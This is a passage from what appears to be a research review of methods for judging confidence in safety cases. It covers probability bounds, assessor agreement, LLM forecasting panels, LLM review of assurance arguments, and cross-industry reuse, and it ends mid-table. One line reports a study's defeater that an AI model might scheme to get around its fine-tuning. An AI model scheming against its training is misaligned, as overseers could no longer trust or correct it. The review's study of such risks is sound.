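Nine techniques gave the expected answer on the inventors' example, at least roughly, and a silly one on a close variant of it. Repeating an example shows whether the instructions are complete and the arithmetic is right, but not whether the rule is a good one, because everybody is applying the same rule to the same numbers. Testing the rule takes a new case where people already know roughly what the answer should be. The new cases here were very close to the old ones, often with the same notation and weights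 and just a longer list of hazards. Moving a technique from infusion pumps to ventilators would change more than that.

The counterexamples don't show how often the techniques go wrong in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might fail in these cases and still be right in most real ones, but they point out that only a study of typical analysts with typical arguments could show that. They also didn't ask people to judge the same arguments without a technique, so the study is not evidence that unaided judgement does better. It does show that a plausible worked example gives little support for using a technique somewhere new.

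### A reply that uses probability bounds

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose a method that they say avoids all of these counterexamples. Rushby's research institute, SRI, published the paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, in December 2025. The method defines confidence in a claim as the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and the assessor works up from the evidence to the top of the argument.

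The difficulty is how to combine several subclaims. Suppose that one has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8. The probability that both are true depends on how they are related. It can't be more than 0.8, and it can't be less than 0.7, because the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2. By similar reasoning, the probability that at least one is true must lie between 0.9 and 1. Statisticians call these limits *Fréchet bounds*, and they hold however the claims are related. In general, for two claims with probabilities *a* and *b*,

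`max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)`

`max(a, b) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, a + b)`

The older version of the method always used the probability that every subclaim is true, calculated either by multiplying the subclaims' probabilities or by taking the lower bound. This gave very low confidence for any large argument, whatever its merits. In the new version, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine all the ways the parent claim could be false and ask how many of these the subclaims together rule out.

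Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis covers only part of what the tests covered, it adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%, the lower bound for "at least one". The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, which here is that the two kinds of evidence are different enough. With 90% confidence in that claim, the 99.5% falls to just under 90%.

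Each hazard covers a different part of the concerns, so for hazards the method takes an average weighted by each one's share of the risk. The table shows the results of some of the formulas for the same three subclaims, with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, relation unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
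| All must be true, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others cover | largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each independently addresses the same concerns | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

Two assessors who agree about every piece of evidence could therefore report anything from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how they think the subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several of the formulas when the relation is unclear, to see whether the choice changes the result. That is sensible, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

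The method fixes the problem with incomplete hazard lists. It treats the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that claim. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90% and confidence in the list falls to 0.1%, the method gives an overall confidence of 0.09% instead of 86%.

It doesn't fix the failed proof in the same way, because averaging over hazards is the same arithmetic that hid the bad proof before. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are also not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They deal with this by requiring the assessor to first establish that the argument is logically sound and look for *defeaters*, or reasons why it might fail. Nobody would accept as true a claim they were only 5% confident in, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average.

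This is a fair answer to the counterexample as written, since the assessor there already knows that the proof is bad. But it means that the assessor catches the flaw through the screening rather than the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby more or less agree, as they treat the numbers as a supplement to logical checking. Whether the method works for new users then depends mainly on how well they do the screening, which no formula can determine.

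Their reply on relabelling is weaker. They call the example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally, and add that splitting a test campaign into ten parts would lower confidence in each part. That is true of test campaigns, but not obviously of a hazard that engineers have redescribed as ten smaller ones, each with the same quality of evidence. Their own formula supports a better defence. If the weights are proportional to risk, ten small hazards together weigh as much as the large one they replaced, and the answer doesn't change. The problem arises only with equal weights, which Graydon and Holloway found in every example over hazards for which the inventors gave weights.

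Bloomfield and Rushby report no outside test of the new formulas, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both old ones in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied them to a fragment of a safety case with only seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubted that anyone could reach this for claims about uncertain future events. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the old formulas for general use. In their report, they rework part of this example, and the new method gives the same 22% as simple multiplication because each step in that part depends on the one before.

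Engineers at the Norwegian company DNV responded to the same critique with a method that doesn't use numbers. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) treats every claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. A single uncertain hazard therefore stops the top claim from counting as true, however strong the evidence on the other hazards. But the method doesn't distinguish a small doubt from a large one. Hafver and colleagues demonstrate it on a tool that finds cracks in images, and say they have not yet tested it on real cases.

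### Estimates from a panel of language models

All the probabilistic methods need starting numbers, and different experts may supply very different ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these numbers reproducible by replacing the experts with a language model. They adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own.

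Their panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy received one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and a setting that made its answers more varied. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed little between rounds. This weighting is debatable, since a copy that revises its estimate for a good reason loses influence.

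Barrett and colleagues checked the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions dated from after the model's training data ended, and their answers had since become known. The panel was better *calibrated* than the human forecasters, meaning that events it rated at, say, 70% came closer to happening 70% of the time, even though the humans had up to several months' more news to work with. The panel was also more likely to be wrong on questions where it disagreed more, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

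They then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters to a safety case on AI and cyberattacks, and ran the whole procedure ten times. The answers varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The panel rated seven of the defeaters at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning, at 19%.

The procedure is repeatable, but it is harder to tell whether its answers are any good. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable too. The model gave seven quite different doubts nearly the same probability. This might reflect the facts, or the model might give about 70% to any worry that sounds reasonable. Ten runs of one model can't distinguish these explanations. Fifty copies of a model are also not independent experts, whatever roles they play,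 because they learned from the same data.

The Metaculus result helps less than it seems to, because using it here assumes that it transfers from public questions about events that either happened or didn't to doubts about a particular company's safety argument, most of which will never have a recorded answer. A more informative check would be to put the same eight defeaters to a panel built on a different company's model, and to some human experts.

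### Measuring agreement

A method should give similar results when different people use it. Agreement doesn't prove that the results are right, but if competent people apply a method to the same argument and get very different answers, the method isn't measuring the argument's strength.

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that two assessors each judge 100 safety cases.

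| | Second assessor accepts | Second assessor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First assessor rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 80% of cases, so they would often agree even if they decided by drawing lots. Both would accept 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the assessors actually achieve:

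`kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375`

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low in this example because, of the 30 cases that at least one assessor rejected, both rejected only 10. This matters for safety because a company with a weak safety case would have a good chance of getting it accepted by choosing the right assessor.

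Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the same two people had both accepted 40 cases, both rejected 40 and split on 20, their raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.6. Kappa can therefore be lower in a new country or industry because assessors there see fewer bad cases, even if they are just as consistent.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the neighbouring field of AI security, two assessors used the same written scale, from 0 to 3, to score the strength of 30 security controls. They gave the same score to 18 controls (60%) and were within one level of each other on 29 (96.7%). Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.58 when a one-level difference counted as a third of a complete disagreement and 0.73 when it counted as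 a ninth.

The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that were documented but not shown to be in use. For instance, a document might describe a security scan without evidence that it ran automatically before each release. Safety cases would probably cause similar disagreements, because they also contain a lot of written description. The figures are rough even for security, since they come from only two assessors and 30 scores.

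### Experiments with people

Researchers have rarely tested agreement on safety arguments directly. Of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined, only the technique by Cyra and Górski and the one by Nair and colleagues had any empirical assessment.

Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year Master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on the type of argument involved. They divided the students into three groups, one for each of three kinds of reasoning step, and gave each student five simple arguments. They told the students how good the premises were and asked them to rate how strongly they supported the conclusion, on a scale with verbal labels such as "with very high confidence". Some questions came up twice.

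When students answered the same question again, their answers typically differed from their first ones by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the scale, depending on the kind of argument. Their answers differed from the technique's by 0.66 to 1.10 steps. The technique therefore came about as close to a student's answer as the student did on a second try, which is nearly the best that could be expected.

This result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the technique is accurate. The experiment treated the technique's output as the correct answer, and Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters. They don't appear to have held back any data for an independent check. Graydon and Holloway also note that the students may all have judged the arguments badly, and that experienced safety engineers might judge them differently.

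The experiment also did not directly measure whether students agreed with each other. As a rough estimate, if students departed from the technique's answers independently of each other, two students would typically differ by about 0.9 to 1.6 steps on the same conclusion. With only four verdicts, from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and six levels of confidence, a difference of this size could easily change a decision.

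Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether using it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. The respondents were experts, but they were judging the technique from a talk, and study participants often try to give the answer they think the researchers want. Opinion seems less favourable outside such studies. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) were sceptical of putting numbers on confidence.

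Some evidence suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a project that replaced outside assessment with reviews by parties whose interests conflicted. The operator of a computer service reviewed the developer's argument, because a badly built system would make the operator's job harder. That review led to ten revisions, while the review of how the service would run led to two. The service's users couldn't point to any weaknesses in the latter.

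The study attributes the difference to expertise. That is plausible, though the operator's documents may simply have had fewer flaws. Expertise also caused difficulties, because the operator sometimes demanded more evidence than the developer could supply and the system's owner had to step in. The users' result is the worrying one for transfer, because they found no problems even though they had every reason to look for them and a procedure for reporting them.

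### Language models that write and review arguments

Language models make this kind of research much easier, since a model can review the same safety case a hundred times. Models are also starting to apply these methods themselves. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) investigates whether there is scientific evidence to support such uses. One of its examples is a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that AI could automatically generate the documents for certifying aircraft.

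Some of the work covers a single system. For example, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang had language models write a safety case for a self-driving platform. Like reproducing a worked example, a good result on one system would be little evidence that the method works on another.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established criteria for reviewing safety arguments into formal rules, wrote prompts based on the rules, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported others that did not exist, and some of their comments were too general to help the people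 writing the case. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

All four models are now well behind the best available, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The choice of measures matters more, because a review can be coherent, informative and useful and still miss a flaw that would hurt somebody. Planting known flaws would test whether reviewers find them, and would allow a direct comparison between models and people.

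In one of two small experiments in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025), Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and then back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept the meaning for another 148. For the other 36, or about 13%, the meaning changed or disappeared. One claim about "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" came back as a claim about "complexities", and another lost the words "necessary to support safe operations".

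An error rate of 13% per claim is high when an argument may have hundreds of claims. The true rate could be higher, because translating back doesn't reveal every mistake. Some of the "claims" were headings without a verb, such as "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model treats this as a claim that the assessment is adequate, when the author only meant that someone had performed it, the English version will consistently repeat the mistake.

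In the other experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini each read the same project report and listed possible defeaters. Both lists included many of the same defeaters, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Only Gemini listed faults in the logic of the assurance case, and only ChatGPT listed misunderstandings by the people relying on it.

Bloomfield then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and later catch some more. If most of the second catch already have tags, there probably aren't many other fish in the lake. For two lists of defeaters the estimate is

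`total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists`

Two lists of 20 with 13 items in common, for instance, would give an estimate of about 31 defeaters in total. Bloomfield's estimates were about 70 defeaters overall and about 30 important ones, which would mean that each model had missed a fair number. He calls the figures speculative, and they are more likely to be too low than too high, because the formula assumes that the two lists are independent, while models trained on similar data tend to list and miss the same things. Neither model listed the specific defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although both named the general type.

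## Industrial case studies of reuse on another product or in another industry

A company that has certified a computer for trains may want to sell it to aircraft makers without paying for all the safety work again. It can't simply hand over the old documents, because aviation standards have different requirements and sometimes use the same words with different meanings. The *Booklet on certification topic analysis* (2014) likens the separate standards for trains, cars and aircraft to a Tower of Babel.

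Several European projects have tried to make this kind of reuse easier. They worked with real products and professional engineers, so their case studies are more realistic than experiments with students. But each method's developers usually also ran the case study and wrote it up.

### From trains to aircraft

Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues (2017), in *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains*, present a method for working out how much of a product's safety documentation is still usable in another industry. They tried it on an *execution platform*, a computing unit with its operating system, that was moving from railways to aircraft. The platform already complied with EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, and now had to comply with DO-178C. An earlier paper on the case, Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues (2015), in *An Industrial Experience in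 Cross Domain Assurance Projects*, describes four steps:

1. Engineers enter both standards into a software tool in the same format, as linked requirements, activities and documents.
2. They compare the standards item by item and record whether each item has a full equivalent, a partial equivalent or none. This record is the *equivalence map*.
3. They trace each objective in the railway standard to the aircraft objectives that it helps to meet.
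4. They list the extra work needed wherever the match is partial or missing.

The comparison gave these results:

| Match between the standards | Share of items | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 27.75% | Reuse the railway evidence |
| Partial | 53% | Reuse it and add what is missing |
| None | 19.23% | Start afresh, or show that the item does not apply |

Only about a quarter of the items carry over unchanged, even though both standards deal with safety-critical software. Some of the gaps exist because the two industries divide the work differently. The railway standard has sections on roles and responsibilities and on maintenance that have no counterpart in DO-178C. Aviation has similar requirements for maintenance and validation, but they apply to the whole aircraft. A company that supplies only the computer can't fill these gaps alone, because the aircraft maker does that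 part of the work.

Aviation also emphasises some things more than the railways do, including *transition criteria*, the conditions a project must meet before it moves from one development phase to the next. If nobody recorded these during the railway project, the company can't easily produce the evidence years later.

The partial matches need the most judgement. The tool automatically creates compliance records for the new project from partial matches as well as full ones. The method also lists the activities still missing, but an engineer in a hurry might see a nearly complete set of records and underestimate how much of it depends on work nobody has done yet.

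The savings that Ruiz and colleagues report are hard to interpret. They estimate that 41.5% of all assurance and certification effort goes into activities that their approach could improve. They put the effort saved at about 26.95% "based on our experience" and at 54.4% with their approach. The lower figure may be the saving when engineers match documents by hand, and the higher one the saving with the tool, but it isn't clear what either is a percentage of. If the 54.4% applies only to the activities that the approach could improve, the saving is about 23% of the total effort (0.544 × 41.5%).

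The five authors gathered these values themselves. Two of them worked at Thales Avionics, so the team knew what aircraft certification involves, but no second team did the same job in the usual way for comparison. The plan was to submit the finished documents for certification, but the 2015 paper does not report a decision by an aviation authority. The 2017 article describes the method as validated with practitioners and concludes that it can reduce costs. Neither validation with practitioners nor a reduction in costs would show whether the engineers had judged the partial matches correctly.

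A similar study looked at the tools engineers use to check safety-critical systems. These tools also need approval, because a faulty one could miss a dangerous error. For *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts*, Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues worked with the Austrian company TTTech on a tool for checking data networks. They compared the approval process in DO-330, a supplement to DO-178C, with the one in IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. Writing the source code was the only task that was the same in both.

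They then divided the safety argument into three branches in GSN. A company could reuse all of the branch on common tasks and part of the branch on partly common tasks, but would have to rewrite the branch on standard-specific tasks. They expect most of the effort to go into the last branch. That seems optimistic, because the fully reusable branch contains only one task and the partly common tasks will also take work. They had not yet measured the gain from reuse.

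Gallina and colleagues left cars out of the comparison because the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, already accepts tools developed under DO-330, even for its most demanding projects. In effect, a standards committee has claimed that the transfer is valid, so individual companies don't have to argue the point, but they all depend on the committee having been right.

### One word with two meanings

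The 2017 article came out of OPENCOSS, a European Union research project covering railways, aircraft and cars. Its members were four academic partners and 13 companies, including manufacturers, safety assessors and certification authorities. Simula's *OPENCOSS* lists the project's first objective as a common safety certification language that would help industries recognise each other's approvals.

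Reuse can be difficult because engineers in different industries can use the same word to mean different things. *The role of the safety-case lexicon in cross-domain translation* (Attwood, 2013) gives an example in which US military engineers develop monitoring software to check whether an aircraft's landing gear has come down. A European car project then reuses it to check whether the brakes have failed to operate. Both industries require engineers to identify hazards, but they define "hazard" differently.

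| | US military standard (MIL-STD-882D) | Car standard (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Any condition that could hurt people or damage equipment, property or the environment | A possible source of harm that results from a malfunction |
| Related event | *Mishap*: an unplanned event that does such harm | *Hazardous event*: a hazard combined with a particular operating situation |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the monitor works as designed but its warning is easy to misread. This is a hazard under the military definition but not under the car standard, because nothing has malfunctioned. An engineer who copied the military hazard list into the car project would include some items that don't belong there. The list would also lack the driving situation, which the car standard needs. Brake failure is the same hazard on a motorway as in a car park, but the two are different hazardous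 events. Attwood adds that timing matters more for the brakes than for the landing gear, so evidence that the monitor responds quickly enough for an aircraft may not be good enough for a car.

The common certification language that OPENCOSS developed has a small core of general concepts, such as "activity", "objective" and "artefact", which all the industries share. Each standard, company and project keeps its own glossary instead of adopting a single set of terms. Engineers record how terms in different glossaries relate, including where they differ. The software shows these relationships, but the engineers decide whether the terms are similar enough to justify reuse.

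This was less than the project team had hoped for. By the end of 2013, Attwood thought that a real common language for safety was still a very long way off, for political and academic reasons as well as technical ones. She proposed comparing standards in pairs instead. In her slides, she concluded that "push-button reuse" of safety arguments isn't possible and questioned whether it would be desirable.

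Comparing standards in pairs is a lot of work. de la Vara, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Based Specification of Safety Compliance Needs for Critical Systems*, checked the project's format for describing standards against 37 of them. Describing all 37 takes one model each, but comparing every pair takes 666 equivalence maps (37 × 36 / 2). Companies only need maps for the moves they want to make between standards, but a map goes out of date when a committee revises either standard.

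Even an up-to-date map may not suit every company. De la Vara and colleagues point out that suppliers usually interpret and apply a standard in their own way. If a railway company has always read a requirement loosely, its evidence may fall short of an aircraft requirement that the map lists as equivalent. So a company has to check a map that worked for another company before using it.

Better vocabulary also can't make up for information that nobody wrote down. *Challenges for Reuse in a Safety-Critical Context* (2014), based on interviews with companies in several industries, reports that one main challenge is showing that the assumptions behind a reused component's safety evidence still hold in the new system. A glossary helps engineers compare two stated assumptions, but not if the original team never thought to mention one of them, such as that the landing gear moves slowly.

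### Eleven case studies of one tool

OPENCOSS was one of several projects that led to AMASS, a larger European project that built an open-source software platform for safety and security assurance. The platform lets engineers keep system models, evidence, safety arguments and compliance records in one place. De la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle report in *Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* how the platform performed in 11 industrial case studies from aerospace, cars, avionics, industrial automation and railways.

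The evaluation had two parts. The first recorded which platform features each company used in its case study. In the second, practitioners filled in a table with their main concerns, the main benefits they had found and the main improvements they wanted. There was no standard questionnaire. The researchers grouped the answers into 31 kinds of benefit, mentioned 69 times in total, and 22 kinds of improvement, mentioned 51 times.

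The most common benefit, in six of the 11 case studies, was being able to model a system with its assurance in mind. The most common complaints, each raised in seven, were that the platform was hard to use and that it did not connect well enough with other tools. Practitioners in four case studies wanted it to run faster, and those in four, with some overlap, wanted help setting up the sequence of tasks.

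de la Vara and colleagues conclude that the platform is a feasible way to do assurance work, which the results support. Engineers in five industries completed 24 different tasks with it. The authors also take encouragement from the fact that practitioners named more benefits than improvements, but this means less, because the totals depend on how finely the researchers divided the answers into categories.

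The eleven case studies cover five industries, but they are not a broad test of transfer between industries, because most of the companies used the platform on their own kind of product. Judging by their titles, only one of the 24 tasks involved moving safety evidence from one industry to another. In that task, Honeywell reused material from the car industry in avionics.

The results for reuse were also weak. Only two of the 31 kinds of benefit concern reuse, and each came up in just one case study. At Schneider Electric, engineers reused product designs and validation reports between projects on control equipment for electrical substations. At Assystem, the benefit was reusing processes for automated vehicles. Honeywell and Infineon both set out to reuse evidence, in Infineon's case safety evidence within a family of products. Honeywell's practitioners named seven benefits, none of them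 about reuse. Practitioners at both companies asked for the platform to provide better support for reassessing a system.

de la Vara and colleagues were surprised by this and offer some possible explanations. The platform's support for reuse might be too basic, or so far ahead of current practice that the practitioners didn't recognise its value. The choice of case studies may also have played a part. The data can't separate these explanations, since only a few companies tried the relevant features at all. For example, just two of the 11 used the feature for mapping one standard to another.

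The developers did not fill in the tables, and most of the users had not helped to build the platform. But the developers trained the users, answered their questions throughout and wrote up the results. Five of the companies had also taken part in earlier projects that AMASS built on, so their engineers were likely to be better prepared, and perhaps more sympathetic, than those at a company that had only downloaded the software. This matters because an open-source tool is meant to be reused by people with no connection to its developers.

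The evaluation did not measure savings either, although AMASS had set percentage targets at the start. de la Vara and colleagues explain that companies often lack precise data on their assurance costs. They treat improvements in design efficiency and reuse as indirect signs that costs could fall, so the limited results on reuse also weaken the evidence for savings.

### Three kinds of railway safety case

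Railways have a more settled way of handling reuse. EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling equipment, distinguishes between safety cases for a product, for a type of use and for a particular installation. The table applies these three kinds to a hypothetical level-crossing controller.

| Kind of safety case | What it might claim | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | The controller detects its own faults and lowers the barriers if it fails | Any use that meets the stated conditions |
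| Generic application | A standard crossing design that uses this controller is safe on single-track lines up to a given speed | Any crossing of that type |
| Specific application | The crossing at Mill Lane is safe | Mill Lane only |

The first two kinds are meant for reuse. According to the introduction to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the latest edition, accepting another country's approvals is intended to avoid reassessing generic products and applications, but not specific installations. A later section covers how far national regulators accept each other's approvals in practice.

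A company that wants to open the crossing still has to write the third kind. In Ireland, the railway regulator's requirements are set out by O'Sullivan, in *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*. Applicants may cite generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but the regulator will accept a project only on the basis of an application-specific case. Among other things, the applicant must provide:

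- the exact version of the equipment and its position on the network
- its interfaces with the rest of the railway, including the operator's system for managing safety
- the environmental conditions at the site
- the people responsible for each safety task, with evidence that they are competent
- the hazards, which the applicant should look for with checklists, past accident reports and expert workshops
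- evidence that the installed system meets its safety requirements

Every chapter must also list its assumptions, dependencies and constraints, so that an assessor can check the transfer claim line by line. For example, the generic safety case for the controller might require a clear view of the road for 100 metres, and the safety case for Mill Lane would then have to show that drivers there have one. Engineers call such requirements *safety-related application conditions*.

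This is better than copying a finished argument and hoping it fits, but it still depends on the generic case including the right conditions. If nobody considered a crossing next to a school when writing the generic case, it may lack a condition about groups of children. The expert workshop for the specific case might catch the omission, provided the experts don't assume the generic case already covers everything.

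The 2018 edition of the standard, reproduced in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2019), added requirements on reusing existing systems and on safety cases for specific applications. But the standard is a set of rules, not a study, and it contains no figures on how often the specific safety case uncovers a condition that the generic one missed. Such figures would be the best evidence that separating the two works.

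Reuse on the railways also remains harder than the three-part scheme suggests. *Summary of findings and recommendations from study on modular certification and homologation* (Mayer-Buschmann, Spindler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether several signalling programs could share one ordinary computer, as programs in other industries do. The certification documents for railway software currently name the exact hardware, operating system, firmware and configuration, so even a small update may require new documents or another certification.

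If programs from different suppliers shared a computer, that computer would fall under several certificates and safety cases. A supplier that updated the operating system for its own program would change a system that the other suppliers had also certified. Mayer-Buschmann and colleagues consider it almost impossible to arrange contracts and safety management among all the companies involved under the present rules. They also find that the industry treats each safety case for off-the-shelf equipment separately, which makes the work inefficient and inconsistent.

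Most of them work for railway companies or suppliers that would benefit from looser rules, so they have an interest in describing the current ones as a burden. But the problem is real. The certificate specifies the exact hardware because the evidence came from that hardware, as with the pump's slower processor. To certify the software separately, someone has to state precisely what it needs from any computer and then show that each new computer provides it. Europe's Rail's *PRAMS Info* (2025) describes work towards this, including generic safety cases for designs at different levels and a shared database of hazards.

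### A method in other people's hands

A team can also take over a whole method and produce its own evidence. One method that outsiders have tried is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. It covers components that learn from data, such as software that recognises pedestrians in camera images, and has six stages:

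1. *Scoping*: set out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, and where the system will operate.
2. *Safety requirements*: turn this into requirements that engineers can test on a learned model, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian.
3. *Data*: specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. *Learning*: train the model, and justify the choice of model.
5. *Verification*: test it on data that its developers have not used.
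6. *Deployment*: integrate it into the system and test it there.

At each stage of AMLAS, the team fills in a GSN argument pattern with its own results. The method starts from the safety requirements for the whole system, so a team with a poor hazard list could complete all six stages and end up with a well-supported argument about the wrong requirements.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They worked in Swedish research and industry, and none of them co-wrote AMLAS. They produced a complete safety case for the learned component, limited to a very simple set of driving conditions. This is good evidence that people outside York can follow the published instructions from beginning to end.

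They also had to supply a good deal themselves, because AMLAS gives high-level guidance and leaves the details to each project. They combined it with ISO 21448, a car-industry standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, which the ISO 26262 definition leaves out. Several of the stages then called for decisions that the method doesn't make:

- In the data stage, the simulator could supply as many pedestrians as they wanted, but it was harder to decide what should count as "not a pedestrian". They used simple shapes such as cubes and spheres, and acknowledge that artificial examples limit what the results show.
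- In the learning stage, they needed a formula for choosing between models. Writing it forced them to decide how to trade one kind of error against another.
- SMIRK also has a monitor that flags unfamiliar images. They found no settled answer to the question of which part of an image it should examine.
- Measuring how well software detects objects turned out to be complicated enough that the team needed internal training.

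Another team could follow AMLAS just as closely, make different choices and reach a different verdict on the same component. Only a second, independent application to SMIRK would show how much these choices matter. The need for training is also consistent with the earlier concern about users who lack the inventors' background knowledge. The Swedish team noticed what it didn't know and had specialists who could help, but a small supplier might not have them.

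York researchers have been more closely involved in other applications. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) worked with engineers from the company Craft Prospect to apply AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires. For *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked manufacturers of medical machine learning how AMLAS compared with their own practice. They concluded that AMLAS was useful but that healthcare users would benefit from supplementary guidance. Habli, who co-wrote AMLAS, also co-wrote the review.

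Sometimes the method has to change. AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples, and does not directly fit *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Hawkins, one of the inventors of AMLAS, therefore adapted it and demonstrated the result on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. The inventors knew which parts they could safely alter, whereas an outside team might have kept stages that did not fit, or changed something important without realising it.

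Detailed reports like the one on SMIRK are rare. Researchers publish many argument patterns, now including templates for frontier AI, but organisations seldom describe how they filled in another organisation's pattern and what went wrong. Companies are reluctant to publish their safety cases, and inadequate tools may also contribute, since de la Vara and colleagues found that existing software barely supports argument patterns. Failed attempts are probably the least likely to be published, so the available cases may make reuse look easier than it is.

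Case studies of this kind can show that a job is possible and reveal hidden assumptions, such as the different meanings of "hazard", but they are poor evidence that the final safety judgement was correct. A certification authority could wrongly accept the railway computer for aircraft, and SMIRK has never been used to stop a real car. Borg and colleagues published both the software and the safety case under an open-source licence, which makes it easier for others to look for mistakes.

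## A field trial in hospitals

Engineers ran the case studies, which covered trains, aircraft and braking software. From 2011 to 2016, a programme called Safer Clinical Systems introduced safety cases to hospital staff in the British health service. The staff had to write them for *clinical pathways*, the series of steps through which patients with a particular need receive care. One pathway covered medicines for people with Parkinson's disease as they moved in and out of hospital. Another covered the transfer of care between the daytime and out-of-hours teams.

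Liberati and colleagues evaluated the programme and describe it as the first documented attempt to use safety cases in this way. The setting differed in almost every respect from the industries where the method developed, but the evaluators followed the work closely enough to see where it stalled.

Nine hospital sites took part. Eight, seven in England and one in Scotland, joined a testing phase that ran until 2014. Five of these continued into an extension phase, along with one new site. A group at Warwick University had developed the programme. In the testing phase, sites received in-person training, a reference manual, telephone support, and advice from clinicians and other experts. Sites in the extension phase got less help and had to rely more on what they had already learned.

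Each team mapped its pathway, looked for hazards with prescribed tools, tried to control the risks, and then wrote a safety case. It was supposed to include a *safety claim*, stating how safe the pathway now was, and a *confidence argument*, explaining how the team had made the risks ALARP. The main intended readers were the hospital's own executives and board.

Liberati and colleagues conducted 143 interviews, 128 with team members and programme leaders and 15 with senior hospital leaders. They also spent over 850 hours observing, and analysed the 13 finished safety cases. Each site was supposed to produce one in each phase, for a total of 14, but one site in the extension phase struggled with the programme and never did. The evaluators had not developed the method, which is an advantage over most of the industrial case studies. The Health Foundation, a British charity, paid for both the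 programme and the evaluation.

### Thirteen safety cases without a clear safety claim

The 13 documents varied a great deal. Some were precise and well organised, and others were hard to follow.

| | Median | Range | Safety cases with this information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the main text | 20 | 14–40 | 13 |
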